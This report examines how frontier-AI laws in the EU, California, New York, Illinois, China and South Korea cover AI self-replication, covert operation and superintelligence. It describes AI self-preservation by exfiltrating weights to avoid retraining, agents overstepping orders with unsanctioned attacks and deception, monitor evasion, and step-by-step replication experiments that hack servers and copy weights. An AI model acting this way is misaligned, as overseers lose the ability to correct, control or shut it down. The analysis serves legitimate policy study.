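# How the law treats AI self-replication, covert operation and superintelligence

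## The three risks and the laws in play

Researchers and lawmakers associate three risks with the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems: self-replication, covert operation and superintelligence. Self-replication means an AI system makes a working copy of itself on other computers without human approval. Covert operation means a system hides its actions, capabilities or aims from its developer, its operator or the people monitoring it. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across most fields, though each bill that uses the word defines it differently.

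Since 2024 the European Union and several American states have passed laws on the most capable AI models, and members of the US Congress have proposed stricter ones. Lawmakers usually group self-replication and covert operation under "loss of control", meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system.

### What a copy consists of

A modern AI model is physically a file of numbers, called model weights, which are set during training. Anyone who has a copy of the file can run the model. The file can fit on an ordinary laptop drive. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation Palisade Research, reports that the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, which the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download, take up about 119 gigabytes.

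To run, the file needs a machine with suitable processors and software. To act as an agent, the model also needs a harness, the program that turns its text into commands on a computer. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, therefore defines self-replication as deploying a complete working replica (weights, application code and runtime environment) on other machines or clusters without human supervision. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a narrower definition, under which the model must make the copies without anyone explicitly prompting it to. Most of the experiments described below don't meet AISI's definition, because the researchers told their agents to make copies in order to measure whether they could.

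A model can also reproduce by training a new model instead of copying its own file. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) had language models write short programs that train a tiny new model, which then writes out the same program to start the next generation. Five of the nine leading models he tested wrote a working program, with offspring that reproduced in turn. These offspring had around a million parameters (a parameter is one of the numbers in the file) and could do nothing except reproduce. Hintze judges that it would still be too expensive for a large model to pass on its knowledge this way. But a statute that defines self-replication only as copying weights would not cover a model that trains its successor from scratch.

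Which models the laws cover depends on two further terms, "training compute" and "frontier model". Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to set a model's weights. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. The smallest model that copied itself in the Palisade experiments has 27 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues note that Alibaba trained its much larger Qwen3-max on 36 trillion tokens. Training the 27-billion-parameter model on that much text would take about a seventeenth of the operations in California's threshold.

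An internal model is one that its developer runs or tests but has not released. Such a model can still cause harm outside the company. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI prototype was the main actor in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

### How the risks feed one another

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits loss of control into a motive that diverges from what humans intend, the capability to do serious harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. It scores a model on each factor and multiplies the scores, so a model that scores near zero on one factor gets a total near zero however high the others are. This offers one way to connect the three risks. Self-replication belongs with capability, and covert operation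 belongs with evasion. A superintelligent system would presumably score high on both, so its safety would depend entirely on its motives.

To check the score, Huang and colleagues staged 400 cases in which an agent could pursue a harmful objective. They counted a failure only when the agent reached the objective and a second model, acting as monitor, missed it. Across 13 models, the scores and the average failure rates correlated at 0.84, partly because evasion enters both the score and the definition of failure. A law that sorts models by capability alone would treat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro alike, because their capability was similar. Yet GPT-5.2 failed comparatively rarely and Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, a difference the researchers attribute to evasion.

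Hiding makes copying worse because someone has to find and disable every copy. In the Palisade experiments, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. A 2024 industry survey that Air and colleagues cite put the median time for a company to detect an intruder at ten days. That is enough time for 240 rounds of copying at an hour each, although suitable machines would run out long before that.

Researchers disagree about whether a copy could stay hidden. Hintze thinks the size of current large models would make their covert spread easy to detect, at least until hardware and algorithms improve. Air and colleagues agree that copying leaves traces, such as large file transfers and unusual processor use, but point out that companies running AI produce the same traces all day. Both can be right, because a hundred-gigabyte transfer that would stand out at a dentist's office would look ordinary between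 two data centres.

Greater capability helps a model hide as well as copy itself. In AISI's simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fake identities to deceive software developers, and it carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026).

### How far models have got in tests

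The earliest systematic measurements divided self-replication into smaller tasks. *RepliBench*, which Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published in 2025, contains 86 tasks in 20 families, covering how to get money and computing power, obtain model weights, install a copy, and keep it running. One task in AISI's list has the agent fake a selfie and a matching identity document to pass a simple identity check. The five models in the original study posed no credible threat of self-replication, though they completed many of the component tasks.

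Scores then rose quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives results on 11 of the 20 task families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to install a copy and keep access to the machine, which an agent must do to replicate. AISI's index of publications, whose latest dated entries are from 26 October 2026, lists no newer figures on self-replication.

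The Shanghai experiment of February 2026 came closer to a complete act, though in an artificial setting. Liu and colleagues placed each agent on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines run by software that starts and stops copies of a service as needed. They told the agent that it was one of these services and that it had to stay available at all times. An automated process then kept removing copies of the service. Starting more copies under the same deployment (the cluster's record of what to run) did not help, because the process removed those too. To succeed, the agent had to notice this and set up a separate deployment of itself.

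Of 21 model variants, 18 started at least one extra copy in some runs, but 14 never completed the escape. Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped most often, in 70% of runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash exceeded three copies in 80% of runs but escaped in only 20%.

These numbers support only limited conclusions. The instructions did not mention copying, which brings the test nearer to AISI's definition than most, but they included an order to keep the agent's service running. A human engineer with the same order might well have typed the same command. The agent launched a stored image of itself inside a cluster where it already had permission to do so, without stealing weights or crossing a security barrier. The percentages are all multiples of ten, which suggests about ten runs per model. The models date from 2024 to mid-2025, so they are old as of December 2026.

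Palisade's experiment of May 2026 added a step that had been missing, which was breaking into another machine. Air and colleagues set up a host machine with an agent and a target machine running a web application with one planted flaw. They instructed the agent to find the flaw, extract login details, take over the target, move a model and its harness onto it, and start the model. A run counted as a success when the new copy answered requests.

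| Agent | Weights it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

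The widely quoted 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 needs a qualification, because Claude was copying another model's weights. Anthropic and OpenAI run their models on their own servers and let customers send requests, so an agent using one of these models in such an experiment has no access to its own weights. Only the Qwen models, whose weights were on the host, replicated themselves in the full sense. The jump from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is still informative. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two. Models could already break into these easy targets reliably in 2025, and over the following nine months they got better at moving files and getting software to start.

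Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a rented machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed itself there, and its copies went on to Finland and then India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human stepping in. This demonstration gives little indication of how often such chains would succeed. In the laboratory version, when the team had agents launch the next link of a chain themselves, about 6% of attempts succeeded.

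All of these copies needed expensive graphics processors. In October, Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which looked at smart ovens and cheap Android television boxes instead. A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* that GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model with downloadable weights, and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests, from which Anthropic had removed some security steps. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.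 A population of copies on these devices would grow slowly, doubling over days, and could not be switched off from a central point.

### What the tests leave out

The largest omission is whether an agent that can copy a model on request would also do so unasked, which a loss of control would require. The limited evidence suggests that circumstances matter a great deal. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents announcing that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then exfiltrated its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

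In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. But in July 2026, according to the institute's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a single cybersecurity exercise. The published summary does not mention agents copying themselves, but the attacks on outsiders it describes contradict the general claim that models stay within bounds unless someone pushes them.

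Palisade's targets were also easy to attack. They had no firewall or intrusion detection, stored login details where real applications rarely keep them, and came with the right processors. The researchers named each target in advance. Air and colleagues think that finding a powerful, reachable and badly defended server is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. An agent could rent a server instead. *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, Albeu's Albanian summary of reporting by TechCrunch, explains that this usually requires a means of payment and sometimes proof of identity. In the same article, Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says that unauthorised copying may be more likely inside an environment already built to run powerful models. An AI company's own data centre is the obvious example.

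Neither Palisade nor the Shanghai laboratory had anyone trying to catch the agent, so their results don't show whether a model could copy itself and keep the copy secret. That combination should worry regulators most. Outside experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals using such agents than about AI running wild on its own. That ranking seems fair for the near term. But existing law can punish criminals, so an AI system that copies itself unasked raises the harder legal question.

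### The quiet copy

We can apply each legal tool to one invented case. A company is testing an internal model. During the test, without instruction or approval, the model copies its weights to a rented server outside the company and starts running there. It hides this from the company's monitoring, so the records of the test look ordinary. The copy doesn't attack or hurt anyone, break anything or cause any financial loss.

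Nothing like this has come to light. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes AI systems breaking into other people's computers or out of their test environments, both of which have happened, from a full escape, which was still hypothetical in October 2026. The quiet copy would be a full escape on a small scale. It combines steps that AI systems have already taken, getting out of test environments and installing working copies on distant machines. Copying a leading company's best model would be harder than copying Palisade's 27-billion-parameter Qwen, because the file would be much larger and better secured, and the model would need a more powerful server.

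The case is awkward for legislators because there is no victim and no release to the public, and the developer does not know at first that anything has happened.

### The laws as they stand in December 2026

AI companies' promises to handle this risk themselves have weakened while test scores have risen. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the company downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the policy's thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release. That leaves the law, and Huang and colleagues name the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 among the frameworks that explicitly address loss of control.

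The table keeps apart texts that bind, texts that somebody has proposed and texts that companies may follow if they wish.

| Instrument | Kind | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | EU regulation | In force since August 2024; duties for general-purpose models apply since 2 August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary document | Available since July 2025; a way for developers to show compliance with the Act |
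| California SB 53 | State law | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | State law | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | State law | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | US federal proposal | Not law |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | US federal proposal | Not law |
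| SAFE AI Act | US federal discussion draft | Not law |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal) | US Senate bill | Introduced in September 2025; not law |
| Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill (Lord Holmes) | UK private member's bill | Introduced in the House of Lords in March 2025; not law |

The New York dates come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), and the Illinois audit date comes from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026). The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 to postpone the duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties mostly concern uses such as hiring or medical devices, so the delay matters little for self-replication.

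Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the US Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. But Schiff's proposal would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, whereas Trahan's sets no binding federal safety standards. All three have little time to pass, because they lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The British bill is also unlikely to pass, since private members' bills seldom become law without the government's support.

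Among the laws written for the most capable models, only the European and Californian ones could apply if a model secretly copied itself in December 2026. If it did so in January 2027, the New York and Illinois laws could also apply, as long as they cover the model's developer.

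## How laws in force describe these risks

Laws on the most capable AI models cover self-replication and covert operation mostly through broader terms. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk", while California, New York and Illinois use "catastrophic risk". Many of a developer's duties depend on how these terms are defined. For example, a company that must assess catastrophic risks doesn't have to assess a danger outside the definition.

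### Systemic risk in the EU's AI Act

Point 65 of the Act's *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition, defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities at or above the level of the most advanced ones. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", the line of businesses from a model's developer to the firms building products on it.

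Article 3 also defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a systemic risk can exist before any harm has occurred. But the definition of systemic risk doesn't mention copying, deception or control, and two of its conditions don't fit self-replication well.

The first problem is that the risk must be specific to the most advanced models. In the Palisade experiments, a model with 27 billion parameters copied itself, and a company could argue that an ability found in such a small model is too common to qualify. The company might find some support in a statement on the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, in which the experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice urge the Commission to declare that the duties cover only risks specific to the most advanced models. The better answer is that the danger depends on what a copy can do once it has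 escaped, and a copy of a leading model can do far more than a copy of a small one.

The other difficulty is the reference to the value chain. That wording fits a flaw in one model that reappears in every product built on it, but it fits poorly when a copy of a model runs on a rented server, because the copy is no longer part of the chain of products.

The summary of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists no change to systemic risk.

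### Recital 110 and the Code of Practice

The Act's explicit mention of copying is in a recital, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles. *Recital 110*, in the European Commission's online edition, lists dangers that international efforts have identified, including the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". The last three words cover a model that trains its successor from scratch, as the language models in Hintze's experiments did on a tiny scale. The recital also mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which could cover a model that deceives its overseers, though the recital does not list deception separately.

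The Code of Practice goes further and names four "specified" systemic risks in Appendix 1 of its Safety and Security chapter: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. A developer following the Code must always assess all four, according to a summary by CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

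The appendix describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible sources of this risk, including self-replication, deception, self-improvement, power-seeking, resistance to goal changes, and autonomously creating or improving other AI systems.

This scheme treats copying as a possible cause of the risk, not the risk itself. A developer that finds its model can copy itself still has to ask whether people could lose the ability to direct or stop it. To help answer that, the appendix distinguishes the model's abilities, such as evading human oversight and recognising when it is being tested; its tendencies, such as colluding with other AI systems; and its circumstances, such as how easily someone could steal its weights.

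Of these texts, only the article binds developers. Recitals have no binding force of their own, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. A court deciding whether self-replication can be a systemic risk would therefore consider Recital 110, and a company would struggle to argue that lawmakers had not considered copying.

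The European Commission states that the voluntary Code "does not impose obligations". The Act is binding, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026. A company that doesn't sign the Code has to show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. Following the Code counts only as evidence of compliance. The Act reserves a "presumption of conformity" for formal European standards, so CSET overstates the Code's effect when it credits signatories with one.

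Even so, the Code's wording has practical force, because most leading Western developers have accepted it. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that covers loss of control. Meta is not listed, and CSET reports that it announced it would not sign.

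### Catastrophic risk in California

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of severe harm to which a frontier model would contribute in a material way. The risk can come from building or storing the model as well as from using or deploying it, so even an unreleased model can create one.

The harm must arise from a single incident and involve either the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The single-incident condition could matter for self-replication, because many copies can each do a small part of the harm. If a thousand copies each stole $2 million, the total would be $2 billion, but the law has no rule for deciding whether the thefts count as a single incident.

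In the incident, the model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade "the control of its frontier developer or user".

The third item comes closest to self-replication and covert operation, but the law doesn't define "evading" or "control". A model that copies itself to an outside server against its developer's wishes would surely qualify, but it's less clear whether hiding alone would. If a model deliberately does badly on a safety test but still obeys every command to stop, it has misled its developer, but a company could argue that the model remains under control.

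The rest of the statute offers some support for both a narrow and a broad reading of "evading control". Lawmakers explicitly mentioned deception when they defined the critical safety incidents that developers must report, which suggests they meant something narrower by "evading control". However, the act directs courts to read it liberally in favour of its purposes, and its opening findings list loss of control among the dangers that motivated it.

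Three exclusions narrow the definition of catastrophic risk. The first covers information that a model gives out if people can find much the same information elsewhere. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government, so if a frontier model escaped from a military agency's lawful experiment, the government could argue that the resulting danger was not a catastrophic risk under this law. The third covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not contribute materially to the harm. An agent always needs other software to act, but a model that chose its target and wrote the commands would have contributed materially on any ordinary reading. Under a separate section, a fall in the value of shares is not a loss of property.

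The definition took this form late in the bill's passage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of 11 September 2025, *SB 53* (2025), records that amendments had merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk. It also describes an experiment in which a model due for replacement inserted its own code into the computer meant for its successor. The analysis gave legislators an example of attempted self-copying, but the act they passed doesn't mention copying by a model.

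SB 53's protections for employees who report dangers use a second version of the definition, which refers to "foundation models" (the law's term for general-purpose models of any size) instead of frontier models. An employee of a frontier developer could therefore be protected when reporting a dangerous smaller model, although the same thresholds for deaths and damage apply.

### New York and Illinois

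New York and Illinois adopted California's definition almost unchanged. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the Illinois text "virtually identical" to the other two. All three have the same harm threshold, three kinds of conduct and main exclusions.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs from California's law in the provisions around the definition. It applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York State. The word "operating" could matter for an escaped model, because a copy running on a server in Manhattan would be operating in the state even if its developer was based elsewhere. New York also exempts academic research at its accredited universities. The act's findings repeat California's general warning about catastrophic risks but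 omit the examples, so they don't mention loss of control.

The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed law, has no findings. An Illinois court would therefore have less guidance than a California court if it had to decide what "evading the control" of a developer means.

New York's first version was closer to covering self-replication directly. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it required developers to report certain events that raised the risk of critical harm, including a frontier model acting autonomously without a user's request. The governor signed that version in December 2025. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that she had negotiated an amendment with lawmakers and signed it on 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced the old text with California's wording.

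### China and South Korea

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, warns that AI might in future obtain outside resources by itself, replicate, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. Preventing loss of control is one of its stated principles. The framework is not a law; it recommends measures to developers and users and carries no penalties.

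China's binding rules use more general language. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, mainly cover issues such as illegal content, discrimination, personal data and intellectual property. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public. A model that escaped from an internal test would fall outside them. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks but does not mention copying or evasion of control.

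South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Article 32 covers AI systems trained with more computing power than a threshold set by decree. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and must be able to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The article doesn't list specific risks. It could cover self-replication and covert operation, but a company that overlooked both could argue that the article didn't require it to look for them.

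The Korean act also has a category of "high-impact" AI, which covers systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in fields such as energy, health care and hiring. Because this category depends on the field in which people use a system, it is poorly suited to a general-purpose model that misbehaves in a laboratory.

### No mention of superintelligence

None of the laws discussed here mentions superintelligence, but in most cases they would still apply to a superintelligent model. Its capabilities would be "high-impact" under the EU definition because they would exceed those of every other model. In the American states, it would count as a frontier model if its training used enough computing power. In either case, the law would treat it like any other model in the same class, with no extra duty or prohibition.

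The closest language is in the EU's voluntary Code, which lists self-improvement and the ability to automate AI research as possible sources of systemic risk. A model with either ability might help produce something far more capable than itself.

The California Assembly committee's analysis discusses artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks, and the possibility that such a system could create its own successor. It also notes that some experts doubted these "vaguely-defined milestones" were near or even attainable. The act requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. This yearly review does not have to cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so it need not consider whether that definition should include superintelligence.

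### Capability, conduct or harm

These texts define a dangerous system by what it can do, what it does, or the harm that results, and most combine these criteria. The EU's definition pairs capability with foreseeable harm, and California's pairs conduct with the risk of very large harm.

A definition based on capability lets the law apply before a model ever tries to copy itself, because a developer can test for that ability first. But models with the same ability can behave very differently, as Huang and colleagues found. Tests are also vulnerable to covert operation, because a model that recognises a test can hide its abilities.

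Conduct is easier to recognise when somebody sees it. If a law required a report whenever a model copied its weights without authorisation, nobody would have to predict what the copy might do next. Such a law would need to define authorisation carefully, since cloud software routinely starts and stops copies of programs. The agents in the Shanghai experiment, for example, were ordered to stay available, and whether that order permitted them to copy themselves depends on how broadly one reads it. A conduct rule also does little about copying that the model keeps hidden.

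Harm is the most familiar basis for law, and courts know how to measure injuries and losses. A high threshold also means companies don't have to treat every odd test result as an emergency. But if people lose control of an AI, the harm may come only after its copies have spread too widely to remove. The California committee quotes the International AI Safety Report on this "evidence dilemma", in which acting early on weak evidence may prove unnecessary but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared.

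The three risks seem to need different treatment. Self-replication suits a rule about conduct, because copying is a distinct event that leaves traces. Covert operation is by nature hard to see, so lawmakers probably have to rely on an AI system's capabilities and tendencies. Superintelligence is a level of capability, so a law can hardly define it any other way.

The definitions also differ in how easily officials can correct them. The Commission has committed to reviewing the Code at least every two years and can help update it without new legislation. In California, New York and Illinois, changing the definition of catastrophic risk requires an act of the legislature.

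### The quiet copy under the two definitions

In the case of the quiet copy, the developer could first argue that the EU definition does not apply. A systemic risk has to come from a "general-purpose AI model", and Article 3 excludes models used for research, development or prototyping from that term until they reach the market. But according to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its first large pre-training run and continuing through development, release and use. On that view, the Act can cover risks that appear before release.

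If the law covers the model, the model's covert copy of itself probably shows a systemic risk. The developer can switch off the original but not the copy, so people can no longer shut the model down. The Code lists both self-replication and deception as causes of systemic risk. No one needs to have been harmed, because foreseeable harm is enough. The company's best remaining argument would be that the risk doesn't spread through the value chain, since the copy isn't part of any product. Recital 110 weakens that argument because it lists self-replication as a danger in its own right.

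California's definition has no exception for models under test. The model has evaded its developer's control by running on a server the developer doesn't know about. The state would still have to show a foreseeable and material risk that the escape would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage or loss, in one incident. That might be fairly easy if the model could carry out serious cyberattacks, but the state would probably fail if the model was mainly good at writing and arithmetic, even though it had copied and hidden itself in the same way.

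The state could also base an argument on the weights themselves, because SB 53 counts intangible property and the weights of a leading model could well be worth more than $1 billion. The developer would still have its original file, so the state would have to show that the weights had lost their value as a secret, for example because competitors could now obtain the copy. A drop in the developer's own share price would not count.

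## Which models and developers the laws reach

A law's definition of catastrophic or systemic risk matters to a company only if the law covers the company and its model. Lawmakers decide this mainly by how much computing power went into training the model, how much revenue its developer has, and whether the model is on the market. California combines computing power with revenue, and the EU combines computing power with market release.

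### Where the lines are

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A company whose model exceeds this threshold can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on other criteria such as its test results, autonomy or number of users.

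California's threshold is ten times higher and has no such flexibility. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model under SB 53, however dangerous it is. According to the text in AGORA, an online database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) and other material modifications. A developer therefore can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

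SB 53 does not mention the compute used to generate synthetic training text with another model, which a recital of the EU Act counts toward training compute. It also does not count the compute used to run a finished model. This matters for self-replication because a thousand copies of a model can do far more than one, but running them adds nothing to the model's training compute.

A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. The developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a rich company cannot avoid being classed as large by moving its AI laboratory into a subsidiary that earns nothing. New York also sets its threshold for large developers at $500 million.

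| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it |
|---|---|
| Publish a basic report on releasing a frontier model | Every frontier developer |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Every frontier developer |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers only |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to the release report | Large developers only |
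| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use, normally every three months | Large developers only |

The penalties follow the same division. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they don't face that fine if they fail to do so.

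Revenue is also a poor measure of what a laboratory can build. A company could raise $10 billion from investors to develop superintelligence without selling anything. Because investment isn't revenue, the company would not count as large and would not need a safety framework.

### What Anthropic's figure means under SB 53

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The Chinese technology site ITHome reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that many took far fewer. Some of the models below that threshold advanced the frontier of AI capability, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a post that ITHome summarises in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

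SB 53 may still cover Anthropic. A single frontier model makes a company a frontier developer, even if the company never releases it. Kaplan's statement covers only "most" released models, so Anthropic could have models above the line, though the statement doesn't prove that it does. If Anthropic has trained or started training one, it is a large frontier developer.

Most of SB 53's duties apply only to frontier models. A company's safety framework must cover its frontier models, and the company must publish a report when it releases one and report incidents that involve them. None of these duties apply to a Claude model below the threshold, even if it is more capable than a competitor's model above it. Anthropic can still publish the same information about that model voluntarily.

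The figure also establishes a model's status only if Anthropic counted operations the way SB 53 requires. Suppose a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and later builds a new version on top of it with another 4 × 10^25. Neither stage exceeds the threshold of 10^26, but SB 53 counts both, so the new version has a total of 1.1 × 10^26 and is a frontier model. Outsiders can rarely check these totals because AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons.

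Any Claude model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations is above the EU's threshold, so the AI Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities.

McCandlish said that California's threshold had left the Hugging Face breach outside regulation. But the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, says in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* and related recommendations that public data do not confirm whether the internal model mainly responsible for the breach was above or below the threshold.

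### How fast a fixed line goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. If algorithms become k times as efficient each year, a capability that now takes C operations will take C / k^t operations after t years, and a tenth of C after ln 10 / ln k years.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many AI tests on a single scale, so that researchers can compare models that never took the same test. It estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over 15 months (ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years).

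Other estimates differ widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier figure of about threefold a year, which covers only pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, from 2012 to 2023. Its own estimate for 2023 to 2025, which includes later stages, is 16 to 60 times a year.

| Gain in efficiency per year | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough | Compute needed after one year, starting from 10^26 |
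|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 16 times | 10 months | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.7 × 10^24 |

The higher rates deserve some caution. MIRI drew a line through the models that had reached each level of capability with the least compute, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI. McCandlish says outsiders have generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, and such errors could push the calculated rate up or down. For this purpose, though, MIRI is right to measure how little compute a later developer needs to match what an earlier one achieved.

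If a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations were the first able to copy itself reliably across well-defended networks, SB 53 would cover it. But if the compute needed for a given ability fell sixfold each year, another developer could reach the same ability within five months using less than SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, and after about 20 months using less than the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. The European Commission could still designate a model below its threshold.

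Models trained with less compute than either California's or the EU's threshold can probably already replicate themselves in simpler ways. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in the Palisade experiments copied itself, though only between easy targets. On the earlier rough estimate, training it took about a seventeenth of the compute in California's threshold, which is also below the EU's.

Ranking leading models by compute can also put them in the wrong order. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, according to Epoch AI estimates in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. An Epoch analyst quoted there believes OpenAI thought the very large GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

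Superintelligence could widen the gap further. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. The first superintelligent model might then come from a training run of unremarkable size.

### The worry about catching too many models

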